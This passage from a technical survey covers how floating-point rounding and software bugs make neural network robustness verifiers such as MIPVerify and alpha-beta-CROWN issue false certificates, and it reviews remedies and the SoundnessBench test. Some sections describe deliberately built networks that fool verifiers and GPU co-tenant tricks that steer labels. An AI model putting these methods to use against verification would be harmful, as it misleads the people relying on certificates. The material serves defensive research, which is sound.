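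Suppose the margin is p − q, where p and q are quantities inside the network with 2p ≥ 20,000 and q ≤ 10,000.005. The smallest possible margin is 10,000 − 10,000.005 = −0.005. The correct multiplier for the constraint on p is 0.5, but suppose earlier rounding makes it 0.5000005. The solver derives 1.000001p ≥ 10,000.01. If it treats 1.000001 as 1, it gets p ≥ 10,000.01 and a margin of at least 0.005. The error of one part in a million raises the bound by 0.01 because p is about 10,000.

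The same mistake can make a solver call a feasible problem infeasible. A verifier usually checks whether any input has a margin of 0 or less. Here the solver derives a margin of at least 0.005, which contradicts that condition by much more than the solver's tolerance, so it returns "infeasible" and the verifier reports "holds". However, the problem is feasible, because p = 10,000 and q = 10,000.005 satisfy every constraint.

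Solvers and verifiers also simplify problems before the main search. MIPVerify, the tool that Tjeng and colleagues built, first computes the range of each ReLU's input. If the input is never positive, MIPVerify replaces the ReLU's output with 0. If rounding changes an input's upper limit from slightly above 0 to 0, MIPVerify searches a different network from the original, and giving it more time doesn't fix the error.

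Large weights can magnify an error without changing what the network computes. In the two-input network with bias −0.01, dividing all the weights into the hidden units by 10,000 and multiplying the weights out of them by 10,000 leaves the margin at 2x₂ − 0.01. But if the verifier's value for the first unit is now 10⁻⁶ too high and its value for the second is 10⁻⁶ too low, the computed minimum rises by 0.02, from −0.01 to 0.01. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, point out that an attacker could avoid using one suspicious number by building up a factor of 10⁷ from several layers that each multiply by a small number such as 10.

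### False certificates from a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard searched for inputs that refute MIPVerify's certificates. They trained one network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1, and another on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with ε = 2/255. From each collection they chose 32 test images that MIPVerify certified. They ran the networks with five versions of the code for convolution, the main operation in these networks' early layers. This gave 320 cases, and they treated each one as follows:

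1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify only just certified it, so that darkening it by a further factor of less than 10⁻⁷ would lose the certificate.
2. They used the verifier to find an input in the box whose margin was close to the minimum.
3. They made 1,000 passes over this input, each time making random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of it and keeping those that lowered the margin. They then checked whether the margin had become negative.

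The search found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Each of the five versions failed at least eight times. In 35 cases the margin was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ before the random changes, and the search succeeded in all of them. In 18 of these the margin was already negative, so the random changes weren't necessary. The largest starting margin in a successful search was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. Most unsuccessful searches began with larger margins, partly because the verifier had run out of time while narrowing them down.

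The researchers deliberately made every image a borderline case, so the 82 successes don't mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's certificates are false. The experiment also doesn't separate the verifier's rounding errors from the networks'. The networks ran in float32 and Gurobi in float64, so rounding in either could have caused a failure.

Looser bounds gave some protection. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. When Jia and Rinard also chose the network's weights, they obtained a false certificate from CROWN and found counterexamples with all five versions of the code. Verifiers often merge layers whose ReLUs are always on, and the merged layer produces different rounding errors from the separate layers.

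Jia and Rinard argue that verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999 does not reliably account for rounding error, because nobody has proved that the error is smaller than the difference. They note that MIPVerify had even returned "not a number" on networks with some connections removed.

Zombori and colleagues showed how large the error can be by testing MIPVerify with the solvers Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK on small networks with a single input between 0 and 1. They combined 500 random values of one parameter with 17 sizes of the largest weight, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰. The label changes within the input range in every one of these networks, but all three solvers reported each time that the constraints for a counterexample were infeasible. MIPVerify therefore reported the greatest possible robustness for all of them.

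The cause was a sum of the form ω + 1 − ω, where ω is the large weight. The exact answer is 1, but for ω above 2⁵³ float64 can give 0 unless the 1 is added last. The 1 makes the network switch to its other label, so when it is lost, the verifier misses every input that gets that label.

Checking for huge weights wouldn't reliably prevent this, because ω can be spread across many layers. When Zombori and colleagues spread ω = 2⁵⁴ across 20 layers, the typical weight was only about 6.5, and across 50 layers it was about 2.1. All three solvers still failed on 92% to 99% of these networks, depending on the settings, and on every network with a larger ω. A very small random change to the weights defeats this attack, but the researchers expect others to exist. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, so the result matters most when the person who supplies the network has a reason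 to deceive the person who verifies it.

A small test suggests that current tools may have similar problems. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, ran several leading verifiers on nine problems from a 2025 competition benchmark, with a limit of five minutes each. They turned off the attacks that many tools run before verification. Alpha-beta-CROWN then issued false certificates for two of the nine, although for one only on the CPU. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, issued false certificates for the same two when it ran on a GPU.

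Alpha-beta-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the competition itself, where it used attacks and a mixed-integer solver. An attack that finds a counterexample first can prevent a faulty bound from producing a false certificate. Tsao and Talbot blame rounding for the false certificates, but they didn't repeat the runs at higher precision, so they can't rule out ordinary bugs.

### Rounding outward

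The simplest repair is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The standard for floating-point arithmetic provides both rounding modes. In the two-digit example, the verifier computes the lower bound by rounding the two products it adds down to 1.5 and 1.9, and the product it subtracts up to 3.6. The lower bound is then 1.5 + 1.9 − 3.6 = −0.2, which is below the true minimum of −0.02, and the verifier correctly returns "unknown".

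Outward rounding makes some true properties harder to prove. If the margin in the example had an extra bias of 0.1, its exact minimum would be 0.08 and the property would be true, but the outward-rounded bound would be −0.1, which is too low to prove it. With the 53 binary digits of float64, this loss is usually tiny.

The slowdown from outward rounding can be more serious. PyRAT's CPU version, which rounds outward, finished only one of the nine problems in the test. Tsao and Talbot attribute this to the time spent repeatedly switching rounding modes. PyRAT's GPU version does not round outward because it relies on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that gives no control over the rounding mode.

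Outward rounding also has to cover every step. Zombori and colleagues consider the published version of ReluVal not completely reliable because, although the verifier aims to compute reliable intervals, it uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic for the coefficients of its formulas.

Tsao and Talbot's tool, JET, applies outward rounding within constraint programming. Like dReal, it narrows and splits boxes. It works forwards from the inputs and backwards from the negated property, and it tests the midpoint of each box for a counterexample. If it can't decide a box narrower than 10⁻⁶, it keeps searching the others but can no longer return "holds". JET represents a ReLU directly as max(0, z), so it needs no integer variables and therefore no integrality tolerance.

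JET made no mistakes on the nine problems, but it solved only two, both by finding a counterexample, and ran out of time on the others. Since it never returned "holds", the test provides no evidence about the quality of its certificates.

### Error terms in symbolic bounds

DeepZ and DeepPoly, two methods in the ERAN toolkit, track formulas instead of intervals. DeepZ writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1, while DeepPoly places each value between two linear functions. To account for rounding, both methods compute the largest error each operation could cause and widen the formula by that amount. The analysis of later layers then includes this error in the range of possible values.

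The widening accumulates, and its effect depends heavily on the number format. Murray measured it for GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for GPUs, and for his own certifier, which uses Lipschitz constants. His certifier computes a limit E on the total effect of rounding and requires the margin at the centre to exceed L·ε + E instead of L·ε. The table shows the percentage of test images that each tool certified and the network classified correctly, first without accounting for float32 rounding and then with it.

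| Test set | GPUPoly, no float32 charge | GPUPoly, float32 | Murray, exact | Murray, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 90.46 | 95.40 | 95.17 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 49.43 | 0.02 | 79.54 | 78.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 0.02 | 35.95 | 16.96 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 74.46 | 0.00 | 75.37 | 74.54 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 54.54 | 0.00 | 71.25 | 68.33 |

The tools certify regions of different shapes, so results are best compared between the two columns for the same tool. GPUPoly's float32 analysis certified almost nothing on four of the five test sets. Even when Murray used a float64 analysis and deliberately allowed too little for rounding, GPUPoly lost most of its certificates on three of them. He explains that GPUPoly adds a separate allowance for rounding error in every product and that these allowances multiply through the layers, whereas his certifier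 subtracts a single total from the margin.

In float32, both tools lost many certificates on CIFAR-10. Murray raised his result on that dataset from 16.96% to 27.52% by also running the network in float64 and measuring the sizes of its internal values. All the float32 figures account for rounding in the network as well as in the verifier, so they overstate the loss from correcting the verifier alone. In float64, neither tool lost any certificates.

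At lower precision the method can fail completely. In the 16-bit format float16, with 11 binary digits, nu is 1.5 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. The standard error formula requires nu to be below 1, so Murray's certifier does not analyse the network. It also certified nothing on the other networks in float16.

### Safe bounds from approximate solutions

A verifier can also keep a fast, inexact solver and correct its answer afterwards. Neumaier and Shcherbina proposed this for linear and mixed-integer problems. In the example with p and q, the solver's mistake was to treat 1.000001p as p. The verifier can account for the difference if it knows an upper limit on p, say 10,001:

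p = 1.000001p − 0.000001p ≥ 10,000.01 − 0.010001 = 9,999.999999

The lower bound on the margin is then 9,999.999999 − 10,000.005 = −0.005001. This is just below the true minimum of −0.005, so the verifier no longer issues the false certificate.

The general rule applies to any problem that minimises c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, with each variable xᵢ between lᵢ and uᵢ. For any list of non-negative multipliers y, let r = c − Aᵀy be the mismatch that they leave. Then:

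c·x ≥ y·b + the sum over i of min(rᵢlᵢ, rᵢuᵢ)

The bound holds for every non-negative y, so the solver doesn't need to find the best multipliers, or even accurate ones. Poor multipliers only make the bound looser. The verifier must evaluate the formula with outward rounding, which takes far less computation than solving the problem.

The correction needs a finite range for every variable with a mismatch, and it weakens the bound more when those ranges are wide. Interval arithmetic supplies the ranges for a neural network, but large weights make them wide. In a mixed-integer problem, the verifier has to correct the bound for each part of the search space it discards, and any simplification before the search must also account for rounding errors.

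Jia and Rinard considered this kind of conservative solver more practical than an exact one, but wrote in 2020 that such solvers were slow and that nobody had applied them to neural networks. Murray cites a more recent mixed-integer tool, FMIPVerify, which is sound for floating-point networks. Its developers tested it on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

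### Exact arithmetic and exact models of rounding

Verifiers can avoid rounding by calculating with fractions, but the numerators and denominators tend to grow as the calculation proceeds, which slows it down. Jia and Rinard doubt that exact mixed-integer solvers would be fast enough for neural networks. They add that the code that prepares the problem for the solver would also have to be exact, and that the certificate would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic.

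Murray's certifier needs an upper limit on how much each layer can stretch its input. For the CIFAR-10 network, an earlier certifier took tens of hours to calculate these limits in fractions. Murray's took 19.5 seconds, because it did the heaviest multiplications in float64, with a proven bound on their rounding error, and only the rest in fractions. On the image networks that both certifiers analysed, their limits differed by at most 3.5 parts in 10¹¹.

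Another option is to model the rounding exactly instead of removing it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verifiers, including ESBMC and PeSCo, on programs that implement neural networks. On 912 problems, ESBMC in its basic configuration gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. PeSCo wrongly approved ten programs in its basic configuration and 27 with a particular model of the mathematical library. A verifier that models rounding exactly can therefore still give wrong answers because of other faults.

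Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting the network's weights and internal values to multiples of fixed steps, so that its exact results are multiples of fixed steps too. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple removes the error completely. The network must then keep this restriction when it is used in practice, and researchers know less about how to train such networks to be robust.

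### Which tools claim floating-point soundness

Few tools make this claim, and it usually applies only to certain configurations:

| Tool | Treatment of rounding | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | outward rounding | CPU only |
| ERAN, including GPUPoly | error terms in symbolic bounds | the analysis must match the network's number format |
| Murray's certifier | one error limit, subtracted from the margin | ReLU networks without convolutions, with standard rounding after every operation |
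| JET | outward rounding in a constraint solver | CPU and GPU, but no certificates in its published test |
| FMIPVerify | mixed-integer constraints over intervals | tested on very small images |

Murray lists alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2 and NNV as tools that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Four of these finished in the top six in the 2026 competition. Of the entrants that Ladner and colleagues describe, only PyRAT claims floating-point soundness, and that claim excludes GPU runs. PyRAT came third on a machine with a GPU. Its developers say that it uses the GPU for large networks, so the claim may well not cover a PyRAT certificate for a large network.

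## The difference between the verified network and the deployed one

A verifier that uses exact fractions makes no rounding errors, but it can still issue a false certificate. Its proof covers a function over the real numbers, while the deployed network is a program that rounds after nearly every operation. The function and the program usually give the same label, but they can disagree where two classes are almost tied.

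Some properties fail even for a single standard operation. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), always increases with x over the real numbers, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that this is not true in 32-bit arithmetic. For small positive x, float32 values are spaced much more closely around x than around 1 + x. When x increases by one small step, the denominator sometimes increases by one large step, and the quotient falls. A proof over the real numbers that SoftSign never decreases therefore does not hold for the program.

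### How the order of addition changes a result

Just above 2⁵³, float64 can represent only even whole numbers, so a program that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right loses the 1 and gets 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1, the exact answer. The result also depends on the number format. Computed from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in float32 and 1 in float64.

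The same problem occurs with small numbers, on a smaller scale. Tsao and Talbot give the example of (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, which differs from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) by about 10⁻¹⁶ in float64.

Outward rounding protects a verifier from its own rounding errors, but it doesn't protect against a different order of addition. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, compares ways of adding 2⁵³, 1 and 1, whose exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2:

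| Order | Float64 result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

Suppose a network's margin at some input is 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 − 2⁵³ − 1, which is exactly 1. A verifier that adds the two 1s first gets a lower bound of 1 and returns "holds". None of its steps needed rounding, so its answer is correct over the real numbers. If the deployed network starts with 2⁵³ instead, it loses each 1 to rounding, gets 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ − 1 = −1, and outputs the wrong label. A verifier that followed the deployed network's order would have computed a margin between −1 and 3 and returned "unknown".

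### The deployed verification problem

Szász and colleagues restate the verification problem so that it covers what the program does. The usual property requires a positive margin at every input in the region R. Their version requires it for every output that the deployment environment can produce from each of those inputs. If Out(x) is the set of all score lists that the environment can produce from x, and y is the correct class, the property is:

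for every x in R and every s in Out(x), s_y > s_i for every class i ≠ y

Out(x) contains a single list of scores if the program always performs the same operations in the same order, but it may contain many if the order can vary from run to run. A certificate is false if even one of these lists has the wrong winner. Szász and colleagues call a verifier practically sound, and not only theoretically sound, if its bounds cover every list in Out(x).

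Interval bounds provably cover the deployed output if the verifier follows the same order of operations as the deployed network and rounds outward in the network's number format. This holds because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If the inputs to an addition lie within their intervals, the rounded result lies between the outward-rounded ends of the new interval, and the same argument applies to each later operation. The number format matters because an interval computed in float64 for 2²⁴ + 1 contains only that number, while a float32 network gets 2²⁴.

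If the orders differ, the interval may not contain the deployed output, as in the example with margin 1. This restriction is serious because merging layers and propagating bounds backwards both rearrange the calculation. The resulting formulas are equivalent to the network's over the real numbers, but a program that evaluates them adds different numbers in a different order.

Trying every order of addition isn't feasible. There are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and each unit in the first layer of a typical MNIST network adds 784 numbers.

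### Why parallel hardware makes the order unpredictable

A GPU speeds up a long sum by splitting it among many groups of threads. Each group adds up its share and then adds the result to a common total. The hardware prevents two groups from updating the total at the same moment, but it often doesn't fix the order of the updates. The order then depends on how the GPU schedules its work, which can change between runs. If three groups finish with 2⁵³, 1 and 1, the total is 2⁵³ + 2 when both 1s arrive before 2⁵³, and 2⁵³ otherwise.

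Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025). They first tested a simple classifier that adds 1,000 products and checks whether the total reaches a threshold. They chose inputs whose exact total equals the threshold and ran the classifier in float64 on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Over 1,000 runs with a fixed input, the computed total varied by about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ in either direction. When they simulated other orders of addition, it varied by about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The repeated runs therefore covered less than a third of that range, and some wrong labels appeared only once in a thousand runs.

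The effect disappears away from the threshold. When the researchers moved the inputs away in steps of 10⁻¹², the label stopped changing after 700 steps in the real runs and after 2,400 steps in all the orders they simulated.

Other programs on the same GPU also affect the order. The researchers ran matrix multiplications in a separate process and searched for the matrix size that pushed the classifier towards a chosen label. For inputs close enough to the threshold, the classifier gave that label at least 82.7% of the time, even though the input and weights were unchanged. They note that this could happen by accident on cloud services, where several customers may share a GPU.

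They then tested graph neural networks that had not been built to fail, using standard datasets. These networks classify items by adding up contributions from linked items, and a common library does so in no fixed order. The researchers conclude that standard tests can overestimate robustness by up to 4.6% if they ignore such details of the machine. Those tests measure how well a network withstands attacks, so the figure isn't a rate of false certificates.

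### A test of ten verifier configurations

Szász and colleagues tested verifiers on an MNIST network that they had built to behave differently in different environments. It classifies 98.11% of the test images correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another, far below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing.

Ten verifier configurations were tested on the first 100 test images. In one test, the environments differed in numerical precision. In the others, they differed in the order of operations, at several levels of difficulty. All ten configurations failed the precision test and the hardest order test, and all ten passed the easiest order test.

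A verifier can pass an order test without modelling the deployed order if its bounds are wide enough. In the earlier table, the interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 contains the results of both orders, even though the verifier follows only one of them. Passes on the easiest test are therefore weak evidence that any of the tools handles order correctly. The failures prove that the tools that failed are unsound, because a sound verifier must be right about every network, including strange ones. But they don't show how often those tools would be wrong about a network trained in the ordinary way.

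In February 2026, Szász announced two verifiers meant to close this gap, FPSoundIBP (IBP stands for interval bound propagation) and FPSoundSymbolic. They implement an algorithm that accounts for how the order of addition affects floating-point sums. Szász writes that the approach is "uniquely capable" of bounding the numerical errors that the test networks exploited. He described the work as still in preparation for publication and gave no measurements, so readers can't yet judge how many certificates the tools can issue or how fast they are.

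### Failures on networks trained in the ordinary way

A drop from 98.11% to 0.11% very likely occurs only in a network built to deceive, not in one trained ordinarily. But false certificates don't require such a large drop, and Jia and Rinard proved that nearly every network has inputs where rounding could matter.

The proof uses the smallest margin in the box around an input. This margin changes continuously as the input moves. It is positive at an input where the network is robust and negative at an input that the network assigns to another class, so between the two it takes every small positive value, including values smaller than the deployed network's rounding error. At an input with such a small margin, a verifier that is exact over the real numbers issues a certificate, but rounding may make that certificate false for the deployed network. The proof applies to any continuous network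 that is robust at some input and doesn't give every input the same label.

They also measured rounding error on networks trained to resist attacks. When they changed one pixel by up to 10⁻⁶, the scores jumped irregularly. No ReLU switched on or off, so exact arithmetic would have given a straight line, and the jumps came from rounding alone. The five versions of the convolution code tested usually produced different errors in the first layer. An input that refutes a certificate for one version may be harmless for another, so they searched for counterexamples to each version separately. Their 82 counterexamples came from these networks, but all used deliberately borderline images.

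MIPVerify's bounds are nearly exact, so they leave little room for rounding error. It was unclear whether an incomplete verifier's looser bounds would absorb that error. Murray tested this on a certifier he had developed with Tobler and Syeda, which uses Lipschitz constants, calculates in exact fractions, and has a machine-checked proof of its code. The three had stated that the proof assumes the network also runs in exact arithmetic.

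Murray attacked its certificates for three trained networks, one each for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. His search worked as follows:

1. Starting from a test image, it found a nearby input with a different label.
2. It narrowed down the line between the two until it had a certified input on one side of the boundary and, within the certified distance, an input with a different label on the other.
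3. It moved the certified input outwards for as long as the certificate still covered the input on the other side.

He then checked the distance, both labels and the certificate again, using exact fractions for the arithmetic. This produced 30 confirmed false certificates for every network in each of three number formats. Their radii, as straight-line distances, were tiny:

| Format of the deployed network | Radii of the false certificates |
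|---|---|
| float64 | about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| float32 | about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float16 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

The usual radii for these networks are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. The smallest of these is about 70,000 times the largest float32 radius in the table, but only about 16 times the largest float16 radius.

Murray also searched for counterexamples at the usual radii. He attacked every certified test image within its certified region and rounded each result to the 256 brightness levels that real images use. He found no counterexamples on the trained networks. He then altered the three networks to make their rounding errors larger, and with the same search he found counterexamples for 24, 204 and 370 certified test images.

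The certifier usually overestimates Lipschitz constants, which explains at least part of this pattern. The overestimate creates a safety margin that shrinks in proportion to the radius, while the rounding error hardly changes. The margin is much larger than the rounding error of an ordinary float32 network at a radius of 0.3, but almost zero at 10⁻⁷.

Murray's repaired certifier accounts for the network's rounding, so its results limit how many of the original certificates could be false, even though a failed search can't prove that no counterexample exists. For MNIST, the original check certified 95.74% of the 10,000 test images and the repaired one certified 95.65% in its most precise mode, so rounding can have made at most nine of the original certificates false. The same subtraction gives limits of 67 for Fashion MNIST and 1,317 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 limit is probably far above the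 true number of false certificates, since it counts every image for which the repaired certifier couldn't rule out an error.

The evidence suggests that rounding in deployment rarely makes a certificate false if the network was trained in the ordinary way, runs in float32, and is certified at a usual radius. The risk is greater in 16-bit formats, at very small radii, and when an attacker can search for borderline inputs. This reassurance does not apply if the network comes from a dishonest supplier.

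### Deterministic inference

One remedy is to make the deployed network perform its operations in the same order every time. Shanmugavelu and colleagues advise users to look up which library functions have no fixed order, or to run a tool that finds them in the code. Replacing those functions usually makes the network slower, but each input then has only one possible output. Counterexamples can be reproduced, and a verifier has a definite order to follow.

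Even if a network always adds in the same order, the verifier has to follow that order. The network that starts its sum with 2⁵³ is deterministic, and it gives the wrong label every time. The fixed order may also differ from one machine to another. The five versions of the convolution code that Jia and Rinard used all came with PyTorch, and one of them was the default for ordinary processors. A certificate for a deterministic network therefore needs to specify the hardware and the library version, and it may no longer hold after an update.

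This information may not be available to customers of cloud services. Shanmugavelu and colleagues observe that providers often don't disclose the numerical precision they use, or whether other work runs on the same GPU. In their experiments, the order of operations varied significantly between types of GPU when they added background work or divided one GPU among several users. Limiting the GPU's power had little effect.

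### Quantised and fixed-point networks

A more thorough remedy is to stop using floating-point numbers. Quantised networks store weights and internal values in a few bits, often as whole numbers, and fixed-point networks use multiples of a fixed step such as 1/256. Computers add whole numbers exactly as long as the total stays in range, so the order of addition does not affect the result. Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks for this reason.

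Integer totals must stay in range, or the order of addition can change the result. Signed 8-bit numbers go from −128 to 127, and some hardware replaces any larger result with 127. On such hardware, 100 + 100 − 100 is 27 if computed from left to right and 100 if the subtraction comes first. A 32-bit total can hold the sum of more than 100,000 products of two 8-bit numbers, which is enough for most layers.

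The verifier must also analyse the quantised network, because quantisation changes the function. Suppose the two-input network from earlier has a bias of 0.004. Its margin is 2x₂ + 0.004, so the property is true. If the bias is stored as a multiple of 0.01, it becomes 0, so the margin is 0 wherever x₂ = 0 and the property is false. Some methods try to extend a certificate to the quantised network by bounding the difference between it and the original. According to Murray, these methods assume that both networks run in exact arithmetic, so they don't address the original rounding problem.

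Many networks described as quantised still use floating-point numbers for some steps, such as rescaling values between layers. In those steps, the order and precision of the arithmetic can again affect the result. Szász notes that many studies have also found considerable losses of accuracy in quantised models, which he attributes mainly to the way numerical errors accumulate.

### Safety margins that cover every order

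A verifier can also leave the deployed network unchanged and require a margin that exceeds a proven limit on the network's rounding error. Murray points out that the standard limit, nu/(1 − nu) times the sum of the absolute values, holds for any order of addition, so the verifier doesn't need to know which order the network uses. For a plain sum of n numbers, *TAO* (2025) derives the same formula with n − 1 in place of n. In the example with margin 1, the network adds five numbers whose absolute values total about 2⁵⁴, so the limit in float64 is about 4 × 2⁻⁵³ × 2⁵⁴ = 8. The margin is smaller than this limit, so the verifier returns "unknown" instead of a false certificate.

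*TAO* also derives a limit that holds only with high probability. Using it could preserve some certificates, but their guarantee would then assume that rounding errors are random. An attacker could violate that assumption by searching for an input with unusually bad rounding.

Murray extends the worst-case limit from one sum to a whole network. Let D_k be a limit on the total error after layer k. It starts at D₀ = 0, since the network receives its input exactly, and then grows by the rule:

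D_k = α_k · D_{k−1} + β_k

Here α_k limits how much the layer can magnify an earlier error, and β_k limits the new rounding error it adds. If each layer at most doubles an earlier error and adds at most 10⁻⁶, the limit is 10⁻⁶ after one layer, 3 × 10⁻⁶ after two and 7 × 10⁻⁶ after three. The certifier also checks at every layer that no value can exceed the largest number in the format, because the error limits don't apply after an overflow.

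The certificate itself has to allow for rounding twice. The Lipschitz constant L applies only to the exact margin, because the deployed margin moves in tiny jumps. Murray therefore switches from the deployed network to the exact one and back. Let x be the input at the centre, x′ any other input within distance ε, E_x a limit on the rounding error in the margin at x, and E_R a limit for every input in the region:

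deployed margin at x′

≥ exact margin at x′ − E_R

≥ exact margin at x − L·ε − E_R

≥ deployed margin at x − E_x − L·ε − E_R

If the last line is positive for every rival class, the deployed network gives the same label throughout the region. The repaired certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found, in every format. It also certified nothing at the usual radii on the three altered networks, because its error limits for them were too large.

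Allowing for rounding reduces the share of inputs that can be certified, and on trained networks the size of this loss depends heavily on the data. The allowance for rounding grows with the overall size of the input, while the allowance for attacks grows with ε. Murray compared two float32 networks with the same hidden layers. On EMNIST-ByClass, the input could be 35 times as large as ε, and the share of certified images fell by 1.16 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it could be 207 times as large, and the share fell by 27.2 points. The average allowance for rounding on CIFAR-10 was slightly larger than the average allowance for attacks. The loss also grew with width in a series of networks for a physics dataset, from 0.42 points with layers of 128 units to 5.93 points with layers of 1,024. With extra measurements from a float64 run, Murray kept the loss in this series to 1.4 points or less.

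Even this certifier relies on assumptions about the program that runs. Murray tested TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, and found that in float32 and float64 it replaces results extremely close to zero with zero. His proof assumes that the computer rounds such results normally, and TensorFlow has no supported way to turn this behavior off. He shows how to enlarge the error bounds to cover it, with very little downside in float32, though he hasn't checked that part of the proof by computer.

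Faster algorithms can also make errors harder to bound. One of the five versions Jia and Rinard tested uses Winograd convolution, which transforms the inputs and weights first so that it needs fewer multiplications. It doesn't compute a plain sum of products, so error bounds for such sums don't cover it, and its errors are larger than those of the other versions. Jia and Rinard expected researchers could extend existing error bounds to it, but nobody had tested how well this would work. Murray leaves hardware-specific code and low-precision accelerators to future work. Some accelerators multiply in float16 but add the products in float32, and he suggests that modelling this accurately could make certificates possible at 16-bit precision.

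## Software bugs in verifiers and how they are found

A verifier designed to account for every rounding error can still issue a false certificate if its code has a bug. A bug can raise a bound by any amount, so safety margins meant for rounding errors don't protect against it. Programmers usually find bugs by running a program on problems whose answers they already know. For neural network verifiers, most of those problems are easy, while developers build new verifiers to settle hard problems whose answers nobody knows.

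### When nobody knows the right answer

To catch a wrong "holds" verdict, someone has to find a counterexample that the verifier missed. If every attack and every other verifier also misses it, the false certificate looks the same as a correct one that only the strongest verifier could prove.

The 2023 competition included a benchmark of vision transformers contributed by the alpha-beta-CROWN team. Vision transformers are networks that cut an image into patches and compare the patches. No entrant found a counterexample to any of the benchmark's properties, and the verifier Marabou returned "holds" for all of them. According to Zhou and colleagues, Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of a fault in how it used an external solver.

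The benchmark made such an error hard to notice. Its creators had removed nearly every image for which a strong attack could find a counterexample, and every image that a simple verifier could certify, which left 100 difficult images for each of two networks. They now warn that the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems.

The same benchmark produced a similar result in 2026. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, returned "holds" for all 200 images, while the overall winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, did so for 123. ACT wasn't unusually strong elsewhere. On a benchmark of larger image networks, it proved 35 properties and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127. Ladner and colleagues report no counterexample from any tool on the vision transformers, so ACT received full points. Its 200 answers may all be correct, but the competition could not check the ones that no other tool proved.

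A benchmark can keep some false properties to catch verifiers that wrongly report "holds". The benchmark of larger image networks does this, with counterexamples for around 18% of its images. However, many verifiers run attacks first, and if an attack finds a counterexample, the verifier never runs the code that might have produced a false "holds".

### How SoundnessBench hides its counterexamples

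Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to get past these attacks. It consists of 26 small networks of nine designs, with counterexamples that the researchers know about and ordinary attacks can't find. They made each network as follows:

1. They drew 20 random inputs, gave each a random label, and placed a box of radius 0.2 or 0.5 around each one so that no two boxes overlapped.
2. In ten of the boxes they chose a random input close to a corner, with every coordinate at least 98% of the way to the edge, and assigned it the wrong label.
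3. They trained the network to give the wrong label at those ten inputs and the right label everywhere else in the 20 boxes.
4. They attacked the ten boxes and kept only those in which the attacks found nothing.

The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves an input in the direction that lowers the margin while keeping it inside the box. It used 1,000 restarts per box, with 5,000 steps each. Together with a standard collection of other attacks, it failed to find 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. The other ten boxes for each network contain no planted counterexample, so a developer can't pass the test by assuming that every property is false.

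The training in step 3 is difficult because its two aims conflict. Adversarial training, the usual method for making a network robust, attacks the network and trains it to label whatever the attack finds correctly, which tends to remove the planted counterexamples. If the network instead becomes very confident in the wrong label at a planted input, the surrounding scores slope towards that input, and an attack can follow the slope to find it.

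Two changes made the training work. The researchers stopped pushing for the wrong label once its score led by 0.01, and they trained on attacks from the last 300 rounds instead of only the latest one. In tests on one design, four settings with the 0.01 limit kept an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten counterexamples hidden, compared with at most 1.2 without it. None stayed hidden when the researchers used attacks from only the latest round or the last ten rounds.

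The hidden counterexamples lie in tiny regions. On two networks, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly classified input was 0.00026 and 0.00073, in boxes of radius 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. There are also many corners to search, about 34 million in a box with 25 coordinates, a common size in SoundnessBench.

### False certificates from three verifiers

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the benchmark, some of them in two versions, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. For alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT they tested both ways of branching, by fixing ReLUs to on or off and by cutting up the input box. They reported percentages, which correspond to these numbers of false certificates:

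| Verifier | Average pooling (20 problems) | Tanh (18) | Vision transformers (20) | All others (148) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting activations | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting activations | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
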